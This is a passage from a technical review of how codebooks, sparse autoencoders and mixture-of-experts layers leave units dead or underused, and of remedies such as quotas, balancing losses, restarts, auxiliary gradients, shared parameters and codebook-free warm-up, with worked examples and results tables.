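Wang and colleagues calculate how much information could leak. If each token gets $K$ experts on average, a fraction $R$ of the total, one layer can leak more than $K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$ bits per token. With two of 16 experts, that is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The calculation doesn't show how much of this capacity a trained model would use.

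SAEs don't have this problem because they reconstruct activation vectors and don't predict anything. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the method to SAEs and drew an explicit comparison to expert routing. This is the clearest case of someone deliberately carrying a remedy from one of the three components to another.

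Ayonrinde describes an SAE's selection rule as a way to spend a budget. A batch of $B$ tokens and a dictionary of $F$ latents give a table of $B\times F$ scores, of which the SAE may keep $M$. It should keep the ones that reduce the reconstruction error most, and Ayonrinde assumes that these are the largest scores. The rules differ in how they restrict the choice:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token.
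- *Feature Choice* keeps a set number of the largest scores for each latent.
- *Mutual Choice* keeps the $M$ largest scores anywhere in the table.

Take three tokens, three latents and a budget of three:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Token 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

TopK with $k=1$ selects latent A for every token and leaves B and C unused. Mutual Choice does the same, since the three largest scores, 9, 8 and 7, all belong to A. Feature Choice with one token per latent assigns A and B to token 1 and C to token 2, so every latent is used but token 3 gets none.

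Equal quotas would make every latent equally common, which is unlikely to suit the data. Ayonrinde found that latent frequencies in public SAEs from Gao and colleagues roughly followed Zipf's law ($R^2 = 0.982$), as word frequencies do. For GPT-2, the frequency of the latent with rank $i$ was roughly proportional to $1/(i+6.8)$, so the most common latent was active about 14 times as often as the hundredth. Quotas with this shape preserved over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did.

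This evidence supports the view that uneven use is often correct, but it is partly circular. The quotas copy the frequencies of SAEs that other researchers had already trained, and Ayonrinde suggests that selection feedback may have helped produce those frequencies.

The rarest latents were rarer than the Zipf curve predicted. Ayonrinde calls a latent *dying* if it is among the least-used quarter and less than 60% as common as the curve predicts for its rank. An extra loss, aux_zipf_loss, trains dying latents to reconstruct the error that the rest of the dictionary leaves. It extends an earlier loss that did this only for dead latents. The full procedure trains a Mutual Choice SAE with both losses and can then switch to Feature Choice for a final stage that uses neither.

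On GPT-2, both new types preserved more of the model's performance than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and the Feature Choice SAEs had no dead latents. The paper also lists 0% dead latents for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, but the experiments it describes used at most about 25,000 latents (32 times GPT-2's 768 dimensions).

The absence of dead latents also means less when the selection rule guarantees it, because a latent with a quota fires whether or not the batch contains anything it represents. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in about one in 650 such batches, so a quota of one token per batch would make its latent fire on unrelated tokens in almost all the others. Ayonrinde therefore recommends batches large enough for each latent to have something to represent every few batches. A dictionary with tens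 of millions of latents, most of them for rare concepts, would need enormous batches.

The batch also affects interpretation, because under Feature Choice the same activation vector can activate different latents depending on the other tokens in the batch. A fixed threshold for each latent, as in a JumpReLU SAE, would avoid this but would no longer guarantee that every latent fires.

### Penalizing uneven use

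Most expert layers encourage balance with the loss $N\sum_i f_iP_i$ instead of enforcing it. Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is each expert's share of routed slots, and $P_i$ is its average router probability. Molodtsov and colleagues trace this loss to Google's GShard system. If eight experts have loads of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and four zeros, and the probabilities match the loads, the loss is 8 × (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156) = 2.75, compared with 1 for equal loads. When $P$ equals $f$, the loss is always 1 plus the square of the loads' coefficient of variation, and that coefficient is 1.32 here.

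When the experts' loads differ from their average router probabilities, the loss may not reflect an imbalance. If all eight experts have the same average probability, the loss is exactly 1 whatever the loads are. The loads can still be unequal if one expert has a slightly higher probability than the others on most tokens and a much lower one on the rest.

**Codebooks.** Zheng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *ERVQ*, added a "code balancing loss" to audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound. For a codebook of $K$ codes with loads $f_k$, the published formula is

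$$-\sum_k f_k\log\frac1K=\log K\sum_k f_k=\log K$$

The loads always add up to 1, so the loss is the same however the model uses its codes. With 1,024 codes and natural logarithms, it is 6.93 whether the model uses one code or all of them. Zheng and colleagues respond that training replaces the all-or-nothing choice of a code with a differentiable approximation, which they say provides useful gradients. But the loss has the same slope, $\log K$, with respect to every load, so as written it does not favor rare codes over common ones.

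They preferred this formula to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because they expected numerical problems when some codes are unused. That divergence equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of the loads, so it would have measured evenness. The diversity loss in the speech model wav2vec 2.0 (2020) does use entropy. It decreases as the codebook's softmax probabilities, averaged over a batch, become more even.

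In one codec with four codebooks of 1,024 codes, the full ERVQ method raised utilization from 15–41% to 100% and usage perplexity from 102–401 to 653–973. Most of this improvement probably came from moving rarely used codes to recent encoder outputs, not from the balancing loss. When Zheng and colleagues added the balancing loss to that step, two measures of sound quality improved slightly and one got worse.

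**Sparse autoencoders.** Older sparse autoencoders had a penalty of this kind for each unit. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) describes one that compares a unit's average activation with a target such as 0.2 and grows without limit as the average approaches 0 or 1. This penalty discourages both dead units and units that are always on, but using it means assuming that everything worth representing is about equally common.

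The modern version targets only overuse. In a March 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the normal sparsity penalty of a JumpReLU SAE depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs the same as four that fire on 10% each. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $f_i$, so the penalty is proportional to

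$$\sum_i f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the new term matters as much as the old one. With $f_0=0.1$, the single latent costs 2.0 and the four together cost 0.8.

They also considered penalizing only $f_i^2$, which is the expert layers' balancing loss with $P$ equal to $f$. They decided against it because it would make all latents about equally common and so remove the rare ones as well, and the dictionary is meant largely to capture rare concepts.

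In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed most latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and slightly worsened reconstruction. Automatic interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed about the same or improved. The researchers were unsure whether this was real progress, because the penalty might split one uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. In the example above, splitting reduces the penalty by more than half. The penalty could also remove real signals, since *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs trained from different random starts have dense latents that span the same subspace.

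The penalty does nothing for dead latents, because reducing the use of one latent in a JumpReLU SAE doesn't make room for another.

### How much text the balance should cover

A balancing loss computed over only a little text makes it hard for experts to specialize by subject. But most open-source training software counts each expert's load over a *micro-batch*, the few text sequences that one device processes at a time, and these sequences often come from a single subject.

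Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, added up the loads across devices before computing the loss. If there were too few devices to cover the whole batch at once, they also kept a running count over successive micro-batches. Perplexity improved at every model size, for the balancing bias as well as the loss:

| Model | Method | Balance over few sequences | Balance over many |
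|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | Loss | 8.167 (4 sequences) | 8.038 (512) |
| 3.4 billion parameters | Bias | 8.521 (4) | 8.080 (512) |
| 15 billion parameters | Loss | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion parameters | Loss | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128, with running count) |

The larger sample helped because its text was more varied, not because having more tokens made the load estimates less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by estimating the loads from tokens selected at random across the whole batch, using only as many as in one micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch. Weakening the loss did not work as well, since perplexity was still 8.159 with micro-batches and an eighth of the usual coefficient.

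The experts also specialized more when balance was measured over the full batch. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with micro-batches none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Earlier MoE models therefore probably lacked some specialization because of how their builders measured balance.

Early routing choices were hard to undo. In a 100,000-step run, switching from micro-batches to the full batch after 10,000 steps gained only about half as much as using the full batch from the start. This fits the idea that routing depends on its own history, as in Kiselev's model, though the experts had also learned from those early assignments.

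Wang and colleagues define their baseline's balancing loss over a single sequence, while their biases respond to the loads of a whole batch, and this difference may explain part of the bias's advantage. When Qiu and colleagues used both methods to balance load over 512 sequences, the model trained with the loss did slightly better, although the two models also computed their gates differently.

Balancing over more text slows training, because devices can receive very uneven amounts of work even when the whole batch is balanced. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each step took 5.8% longer. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

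The same problem affects quantile balancing, since one bias per expert can't suit every micro-batch. With exact quantiles, the busiest expert in the worst layer still had more than six times the mean load within a micro-batch. Neitemeier and colleagues therefore also add a term to the gradient of each expert's scores, proportional to the difference between the expert's load in the micro-batch and the mean load. After training on 100 billion tokens, local MaxVio fell from 5.38 to 3.49, but average prediction error on the benchmarks rose by about 3%. In a 500-billion-token run with a modified version, local MaxVio fell from 5.14 to 4.15, and accuracy rose from 48.25% to 48.56%. With one random seed for each, neither change in quality is reliable.

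## Remedies that restart unused units or keep them learning

A balancing bias gets an unused unit selected but leaves the unit unchanged. Other remedies repair the unit by moving it to where the data are, training it on inputs for which it wasn't selected, or linking its parameters to those of units that are still learning. A more drastic option is to set the units in advance and keep them fixed, so that none can fall behind.

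### Starting a unit again

A dead code is easy to repair because the encoder's outputs show where codes are needed. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, tested periodic resets on ImageNet. They moved any code selected fewer than twice in the last 10 batches to an average of recent encoder outputs. This threshold, the best of those they tried, catches only codes that are nearly dead. Each image in their simpler model gives 4,096 vectors, so in a codebook of 8,192 codes, the average code would be selected five times in 10 batches even if each batch held only one image.

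The resets reduced the reconstruction error in both of their models, one with a single grid of codes per image and one with two grids at different resolutions. Usage also became more even. The error fell further when the researchers shortened the codes from 64 numbers to 16, but they also quadrupled the number of codes to keep the codebook's total size constant, so we can't tell how much the shorter codes contributed.

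Resetting a dead code moves it among the encoder's current outputs, whether the code was poorly initialized or failed to keep up as the encoder changed. A successful reset is therefore not evidence for one explanation of the code's death over the other.

In 2023, Anthropic introduced a similar remedy for SAEs called *resampling*, which points dead latents toward inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses a version that points them along the reconstruction error instead. Every 1,000 training steps, this version resets latents that fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 inputs. It points each latent's encoder and decoder vectors along the error of the input with the largest error in the current batch, and sets the latent's bias to zero.

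The error is a better target than the input because the latents' outputs are added together. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the live latents reconstruct it as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 4). A latent pointing along the error has a score of 4 on this input and removes the whole error. A latent pointing along the input has a score of 5 but changes the reconstruction to (6, 4), because it adds the 3 that the other latents already supplied.

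As Mendoza-Smith describes the rule, though, every dead latent restarts from the same input. In an ordinary SAE, these latents would become identical copies and then get the same updates, so they could all count as live while adding no more capacity than a single latent.

Gao and colleagues resampled the latents of their ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small four times during training. These dictionaries had few dead latents, about the same number as their TopK dictionaries or fewer. Gao and colleagues don't report results for the same ReLU dictionaries without resampling, so it is unknown exactly how much resampling contributed.

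Researchers seem to rarely restart dead experts, and a likely reason is that a restarted expert needs more training than a restarted code. The best position for a code is the mean of the vectors it represents, so copying a recent data vector into it makes it useful almost at once. An expert is a whole network, and no simple formula gives its best weights.

*Sparse Upcycling* (2022) gives some idea of how slow a restart is. The researchers trained an ordinary network for 14 epochs, converted it to an MoE model and trained it for 7 more. Experts with random weights took a long time to catch up with experts copied from the original network, however many experts there were. Copying only some experts and giving the rest random weights also did worse than copying them all. None of these experts had died, so the test doesn't show that restarting an expert is worse than leaving it unused.

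Copying a live expert would avoid the slow start, but the copy can lose the competition with its original, as many of Shravan's clones did. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) reinitializes experts between stages of training, but does so to simplify a proof.

Experts may also come back without a restart. In *E = T\*H/(O+B)* (2026), an image classifier with a balancing loss had 4 dead experts at the start, 12 after 10 epochs and 4 again after 80. These counts are hard to interpret because the same table lists 12 of the 16 experts as dead and 12 as active after 10 epochs.

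### A training signal for units that were not selected

A restart moves a unit once. An auxiliary loss can keep training a dead latent until inputs start to select it. The best-known version for SAEs is AuxK, from Gao and colleagues. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the error that the main reconstruction leaves. AuxK takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct this error:

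$$\hat e=\sum_{i\in D(x)} z_i\,d_i,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$$

Here $D(x)$ is the chosen set of dead latents and $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, which is about 76 training steps at their usual batch size. Both parts of the loss use the same encoder scores, so AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute. Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic had proposed a similar method, *ghost gradients*, in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. Ayonrinde's aux_zipf_loss later extended AuxK to latents that fire only rarely.

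Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and *tied initialization*, which starts each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder vector, on dictionaries of 2 million latents for GPT-2 small. Without any countermeasure, up to 90% of latents were dead. With either method or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to using the two methods together.

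Tied initialization probably helps because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors start in the same direction, so when the latent fires, it adds something that the input contains. If the two vectors start in unrelated directions, the latent detects one pattern but adds another to the reconstruction. This is likely to increase the error, so training lowers the latent's score.

AuxK doesn't always revive dead latents. Simon and colleagues also used auxiliary losses, but most latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, where the offset keeps many scores negative on every input. Neither AuxK nor a selection bias can train those latents if the code sets negative scores to zero, as Gao and colleagues' code does.

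An auxiliary signal takes much more compute for experts, because computing exactly what an unselected expert would have contributed requires running it. Ordinary training runs only the experts selected for each token, so the unselected experts' weights get no gradient from that token, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) also derives.

DenseMixer, a method from Yao and colleagues that *ProbMoE* (2026) describes, uses every expert's output to train the router, although the model's own output still comes only from the selected experts. Let $a_j=E_j(x)\cdot\nabla_yL$, which is negative if the output of expert $j$ would reduce the loss. For an unselected expert $i$, the gradient on its logit becomes

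$$p_i\Big(a_i-\sum_j p_j\,a_j\Big)$$

where the sum covers all experts and $p_j$ is the router's probability for expert $j$. Unlike the ordinary gradient, this one depends on what expert $i$ would have contributed.

The difference can change whether training raises or lowers an expert's logit. For example, three experts might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of $a$ of −1, −2 and −5, with only the first one running. The third would help most. With a softmax over all experts, the ordinary gradient on its logit is +0.07, so training lowers the logit, whereas DenseMixer's gradient is −0.34, so training raises it.

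The gradient still contains the factor $p_i$, so it is weak for an expert to which the router assigns a probability near zero. The formula also trains only the router's scores, so the expert's own weights get no training until the router selects it. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar gradient for fine-tuning existing models.

With 64 experts and two active per token, running every expert takes 32 times as much expert computation, which removes much of the reason for having an MoE layer. *TradingMoE* (2026) reduces this computation by sampling a few unselected experts for each token. On average, the sample gives the same router gradient as all the unselected experts would, but individual estimates can be noisy. If two of the 62 inactive experts are sampled per token, each is sampled only about once every 31 tokens.

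*Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) introduces SparseMixer, which approximates the gradient terms that ordinary training leaves out. It made a Switch Transformer, which runs one expert per token, converge up to twice as fast. Faster training does not necessarily mean fewer dead experts, and it is unclear how much any of these gradient estimates reduces expert death.

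A simpler solution is to delay selecting among experts. In *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024), all experts learn from every token, and the model selects among them only after training. This ensures that every expert is trained, but training loses the computational savings that make MoE layers attractive. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a compromise called EvoMoE, which trains one expert first, makes several different experts from it, and then moves from dense to sparse routing.

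### Codes that move together

For codebooks, unselected units can keep moving at very little cost if all the codes share some parameters. SimVQ, from *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024), gives each code a random vector $q_i$ that never changes and trains a single matrix $W$:

$$c_i=q_iW$$

When an encoder output $z$ selects code $k$, the codebook loss changes $W$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a gradient step moves every other code $j$ by

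$$\Delta c_j=2\eta\,(q_j\cdot q_k)\,(z-c_k)$$

All codes therefore move along the same line, but about half move in the direction opposite to the selected one, because the product $q_j\cdot q_k$ is negative about half the time. With 128 dimensions, a typical unselected code moves only about 9% as far as the selected one.

SimVQ uses a linear map $W$ to rotate and stretch all the codes together over many steps until they fit the encoder's outputs, whereas a reset moves each dead code toward the data individually. $W$ can hardly shift the mean of the codes, because the random vectors it multiplies average close to zero and a linear map sends zero to zero. The encoder therefore has to keep its outputs centered near zero, or the method needs a separate offset.

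Keeping the vectors $q_i$ fixed is essential. In a toy test with two target points and 10 codes, the SimVQ researchers trained both $q_i$ and $W$. The selected vectors then moved to the targets with little effect from $W$, and the codebook soon collapsed.

In *Group-Wise Optimization for Self-Extensible Codebooks in Vector Quantized Models*, Zheng and Li (2025) compared SimVQ with a standard codebook of 1,024 codes on a quarter of ImageNet. SimVQ reached full utilization by the second epoch and stayed there, while the standard codebook's utilization rose gradually but stayed below 90%. Yet the standard codebook had the better rFID by the end. They argue this is because SimVQ's shared updates make it hard to fine-tune individual codes.

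Zheng and Li's method, Group-VQ, splits the codebook into groups, each with its own matrix and offset, so an update to one group moves all of its codes and none in the others. rFID fell from 6.45 with one group to 6.05 with 32, both at full utilization. With 256 groups, rFID was 6.15 and utilization dropped to 81.7%. The differences in rFID are small, and Zheng and Li found that codebooks with more groups need more training to reach high utilization.

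Larger codebooks benefit much more from sharing. These are results for all of ImageNet, with 65,536 codes (64,000 for FSQ):

| Method | How the codes learn | Utilization | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Separately | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| VQGAN-EMA | Separately, by running averages | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| VQGAN-FC | Separately, in few dimensions | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ | Not at all | 100% | 2.80 |
| LFQ | Not at all | 100% | 2.88 |
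| SimVQ | Through one shared matrix | 100% | 1.99 |
| Group-VQ | Through 64 matrices | 99.9% | 1.86 |

The SimVQ figure comes from Zheng and Li's own run. They also list an earlier rFID of 2.24 for the same method, and the gap between the two results is larger than the change from grouping. VQGAN-FC shows that full utilization doesn't require shared parameters.

Another of their tests shows that the shared matrices learn something general about where codes belong. After training a Group-VQ model with 16 groups, they passed new random vectors through the trained matrices, which doubled the codebook to 131,072 codes. Utilization was 99.9% and rFID improved from 1.87 to 1.76, although half the codes had never been part of training. But a codebook of 1,024 codes improved only until it was eight times larger, then got worse with further expansion.

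A more flexible map isn't always better. Replacing the single matrix with a small neural network raised rFID from 6.45 to 7.66. But TransVQ, which uses a transformer for the same purpose, did well in Lu and colleagues' tests, so the choice of network or training setup probably matters.

### Constraints on each latent

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, also prevent dead latents by restricting the parameters, but they link each latent's encoder to its own decoder instead of linking latents to each other. They noticed that in many trained SAEs the product $w_i\cdot d_i$ of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is either near 1 or near 0. Latents with higher values tended to be easier to interpret, though the correlation was only 0.32. Their method forces the product to be exactly 1. It trains a free vector $u_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

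$$w_i=u_i+\frac{1-u_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

For example, if $d_i=(2,0)$ and $u_i=(0.1,3)$, then $u_i\cdot d_i=0.2$ and the formula adds $0.2\,d_i$. The resulting encoder row is $(0.5,3)$, and its dot product with $d_i$ is 1.

In ReLU dictionaries of about 4,000 latents for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, standard training left about 20% of latents dead, while aligned training left almost none and improved reconstruction. Aligned training also reduced the number of dead latents in TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. Weight tying, a stricter constraint that keeps each encoder row equal to its decoder vector throughout training, also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

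A latent can satisfy Brzozowski and Chung's constraint and still never fire if its bias is low enough, so their claim that the constraint eliminates dead latents "structurally" is too strong. The constraint also can't revive a dead latent, because $u_i$, $d_i$ and the bias all belong to that latent and get no gradient while it is inactive. Aligned training must therefore work by making latents less likely to die, perhaps for the same reason that tied initialization helps. AlphaFold3 without centering would be a good test, since most latents there are dead before training starts.

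Expander SAEs restrict the dictionary in a different way. In Mendoza-Smith's design, each latent's decoder vector can use only a few randomly chosen coordinates, and the encoder row equals the decoder vector. The main purpose is to save memory. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for Pythia-70M, with 512 coordinates, the share of dead latents depended on how many coordinates each latent could use and how they were chosen:

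| Coordinates per latent | Dead latents |
|---|---|
| 7, random | 0.1% |
| 50, random | 0.3% |
| 200, random | 0.7% |
| 200, in shared blocks | 6.2% |
| All 512 (standard SAE) | 0.6% |

Random coordinates therefore didn't consistently beat a standard SAE. The test shows more clearly that forcing latents to share the same blocks of coordinates is harmful, although that version had only two runs. (The paper calls the rise from 0.7% to 6.2% roughly hundredfold, but it is about ninefold.) All the SAEs also used resampling, so the results don't show that random coordinates can prevent dead latents on their own.

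### Would a shared matrix help a router?

A July 2026 survey, *Beyond Independent Optimization*, argues that SimVQ's remedy does not carry over to expert layers. According to the survey, the linear layer breaks the feedback loop in a codebook by making the codes linearly independent, but a router has to choose experts dynamically for each batch of tokens, and no combination of expert weights and tokens can make the experts independent. The survey makes this argument in one paragraph, without experiments.

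Its account of SimVQ can't be right, because linear independence can't explain how SimVQ used all 65,536 of its codes in 128 dimensions. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 such vectors. A linear map also can't make dependent vectors independent.

The contrast between a fixed codebook and a dynamic router is also weak. A VQ model chooses a code for each input, just as a router chooses an expert, and SimVQ's matrix changes throughout training. Independence is much easier for a router. Chi and colleagues' model had only 32 router rows in 768 dimensions, so all of them could be independent.

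A router can also be built from shared parameters. *HyperRouter* (2023) trains one short vector for each layer and passes it through a fixed network, which outputs the entire router matrix. One update can therefore change every expert's row, including the rows of experts the router didn't select. HyperRouter doesn't show whether sharing prevents expert death, because it also raises the number of active experts from two to all of them during training.

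The survey's conclusion may still be partly right for another reason. Moving a code changes both its score and its contribution, whereas moving an expert's router row can get the expert selected but does not train it.

SimVQ replaces about 8.4 million trainable numbers (65,536 codes with 128 each) with a matrix of 16,384. This works for a codebook because its codes mainly need to cover the region where the data lie. Sharing parameters among experts would undermine their purpose, since builders add experts to an MoE model largely to give it more trainable parameters.

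### Units fixed in advance

*Finite scalar quantization* (FSQ) replaces the learned codebook with rounding. The encoder outputs a few numbers for each image patch, and the model rounds each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels. Six numbers, three with eight levels and three with five, give 8³ × 5³ = 64,000 possible codes. *Lookup-free quantization* (LFQ) allows only two levels per number, so 16 numbers give 65,536 codes.

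These codes are fixed and only the encoder adapts, so they can't fall behind it. The rounding rule doesn't guarantee full use, though, since an encoder could avoid some combinations of levels. In Zheng and Li's comparison, both methods used every code. Their rFIDs of 2.80 and 2.88 were much better than the collapsed VQGAN's 3.74 but worse than those of the learned codebooks with full or nearly full use.

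Zheng and Li attribute the lower quality to the frozen codes. The small number of dimensions could also contribute, since FSQ and LFQ reduce each patch to a few numbers. VQGAN-FC, which also uses few dimensions but learns its codes, had an rFID of 2.63. This suggests that freezing the codes accounts for a fairly small part of the gap between FSQ and SimVQ.

Hash routing is the closest equivalent for experts. It assigns each token to an expert based only on the word, so an expert keeps learning as long as its words appear in the text. FSQ's codes, by contrast, do not learn. The rest of the network can't change the assignment, so if one word makes up 5% of a text, its expert gets at least 5% of the tokens.

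SAEs have only a partial counterpart. An Expander SAE fixes the coordinates that each latent can use, but it still learns the values, and its latents still compete to be among the top $k$. Fixing every latent's direction at random would go further, but it wouldn't prevent dead latents, since Simon and colleagues' formula for dead latents describes that very case.

FSQ avoids this problem because its encoder can learn to produce outputs that suit the grid. An SAE has to work with the activations of a finished model, which can't adapt to the dictionary. Fixed directions would also defeat the purpose of an SAE, which is to discover the directions the model uses.

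### Which remedies carry over

Quotas are the only remedy that works in all three systems, partly because they guarantee every unit some inputs. Restarts work for codebooks and dictionaries, whose units are single vectors or pairs of vectors, but there is no clear example of restarting experts successfully. The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Codebooks | Sparse autoencoders | Expert layers |
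|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing bias | Shown to work in small simulations | Not found | Shown to work |
| Quotas or balanced assignment | Shown to work | Shown to work | Shown to work, but expert choice can leak later tokens |
| Penalty on uneven use | Mixed results | Mixed results: fewer dense latents, no help for dead ones | Shown to work, with some failures |
| Centering or matching the data | Shown to work | Shown to work for TopK | Not found |
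| Restarting dead units | Shown to work | Shown to work, usually alongside other methods | Not found |
| Extra gradient for unselected units | Shown to work (NS-VQ) | Mixed results: works on language models, fails with a large offset | Tried, effect on dead experts unclear |
| Shared or tied parameters | Shown to work | Shown to work within each latent | Tried, effect on dead experts unclear |
| Fixed units or assignments | Shown to work, with some loss of quality | Partial version only | Shown to work (hash routing) |

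## Whether full use means full capacity

A model can use every code, expert or latent and still get very little from most of them. Yet researchers often consider a collapse cured once every unit is in use. Utilization is a reasonable first check, since an unused unit contributes nothing, and Reyhanian and Wiskott describe better codebook use as a key driver of the lower reconstruction error in their ImageNet tests.

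### Thousands of codes in four directions

In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) trained WavTokenizer, a model that turns speech into codes, with a codebook of 4,096 codes, and the model used all of them. Its encoder produces vectors of 512 numbers, but the effective dimension was only 4. Four directions can hold all the codes, since eight levels along each give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Every code can therefore be in use even though the codes carry almost nothing that the encoder could have expressed along the other 508 directions.

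In vector quantization (VQ) models, codebooks that are fully used commonly lie in a low-dimensional subspace. According to *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* (2025), these models typically settle at 4 to 10 dimensions. *Unveiling And Addressing Dimensional Collapse In Vector Quantization Models Via Codebook Regularization* (2026) also describes this collapse and attributes it to quantization suppressing the directions with the least variance.

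### How strong directions crowd out weak ones

Zhao and colleagues explain the suppression with a simplified model. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the data vary independently along several directions. The best possible quantizer replaces the codebook and sends $R=\log_2 K$ bits per input. This model can't have dead or badly placed codes, so any collapse in it must have another cause.

Without a quantizer, an autoencoder learns the directions with the most variance first. If it starts by letting a small fraction $s$ of each direction through, the fraction for direction $j$ after time $t$ is

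$$r_j(t)=\left(1+\frac{1-s}{s}\,e^{-4\sigma_j^2t}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the data along that direction. Take two directions with variances of 1 and 0.25, and let $s$ be 0.01. When the autoencoder has learned half of the strong direction, it has learned only 3% of the weak one. Given enough time, it learns both.

A quantizer has a limited number of bits to spend. The best way to spend them is to ignore every direction whose variance in the encoder's output, $\lambda_j$, is below a threshold $D^*$, called the *water level*:

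$$\sum_{\lambda_j>D^*}\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_j}{D^*}=R$$

As the strong directions grow during training, the water level rises. With four codes ($R=2$), the weak direction in the example drops out when its variance in the encoder's output falls below 1/16 of the strong one's. In the plain autoencoder, the weak direction's variance is about 1/65 of the strong one's when the strong direction is half learned. A quantizer used from the start would therefore have dropped the weak direction by then.

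A direction below the water level stops learning. The quantizer outputs zero along it, so the decoder gets no signal. The straight-through gradient pushes the encoder's output to grow, while the commitment loss pulls it toward zero. These signals cancel exactly if the reconstruction and commitment losses have equal weight ($\beta=1$) and the encoder and decoder start with equal weights. Unused codes stay unused for a similar reason, but a direction can lose its training signal even when every code is in use.

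When training ends with $k$ surviving directions, the reconstruction loss is

$$L=kD^*+\sum_{j\ \text{frozen}}\sigma_j^2$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the weak direction freezes and 0.25 if both survive. More codes reduce the first term but not the second, which creates what Zhao and colleagues call a loss floor. The floor can still drop, because more codes also lower the water level and may let another direction survive, but this happens very slowly. In a simulation with 64 directions, the effective dimension was 3 with 1,024 codes, 4 with 16,384 and 5 with 262,144.

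The exact cancellation also depends on $\beta=1$, whereas the image models in the same paper use 0.25. Under the equations, that value allows the encoder's weight along a frozen direction to grow to four times the decoder's before it stops. Some directions could therefore rise above the water level again. This makes the model more useful for explaining the tendency to collapse than for predicting exactly which directions survive.

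### Training without a codebook first

The remedy, *autoencoder warm-up*, trains the encoder and decoder without a codebook until the weak directions have grown. In the example, once the weak direction is half learned, its variance is 1/8 of the strong one's. This is above the threshold of 1/16, so both directions survive when quantization begins.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with VQGAN on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, training every model for 100,000 steps. The warm-up runs below trained without a codebook for the first 40,000 steps. "Resets" means k-means initialization, running-average updates and regular replacement of dead codes.

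| Codes | Training | Utilization | Effective dimension | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Standard | 82.7% | 2 | 87.8 |
| 1,024 | Resets | 100% | 3 | 74.2 |
| 1,024 | Resets and warm-up | 100% | 19 | 61.3 |
| 16,384 | Standard | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 |
| 16,384 | Resets | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
| 16,384 | Resets and warm-up | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |
| 65,536 | Standard | 2.2% | 2 | 83.6 |
| 65,536 | Resets | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
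| 65,536 | Resets and warm-up | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

The results for 16,384 codes are the clearest evidence that a codebook can be fully used without reaching full capacity. Resets brought nearly every code into use and improved the images, but the codes still varied along only three directions. Adding warm-up improved rFID by another 27% without changing utilization. Going from 1,024 codes to 65,536 also helped more with warm-up, improving rFID by 28%, compared with 9% with resets alone.

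A later version of *Continuous First, Discrete Later* repeats the test on the full ImageNet collection with 16,384 codes. With resets alone, utilization was 100%, the effective dimension was 5 and rFID was 7.07. After 20,000 steps of warm-up, the effective dimension was 16 and rFID was 5.35.

The results for speech are less clear. PESQ, a measure of perceived speech quality, is better when higher:

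| Codes | Warm-up | Utilization | Effective dimension | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | No | 100% | 4 | 2.34 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 100% | 11 | 2.28 |
| 8,192 | No | 16.9% | 4 | 2.18 |
| 8,192 | Yes | 100% | 17 | 2.43 |
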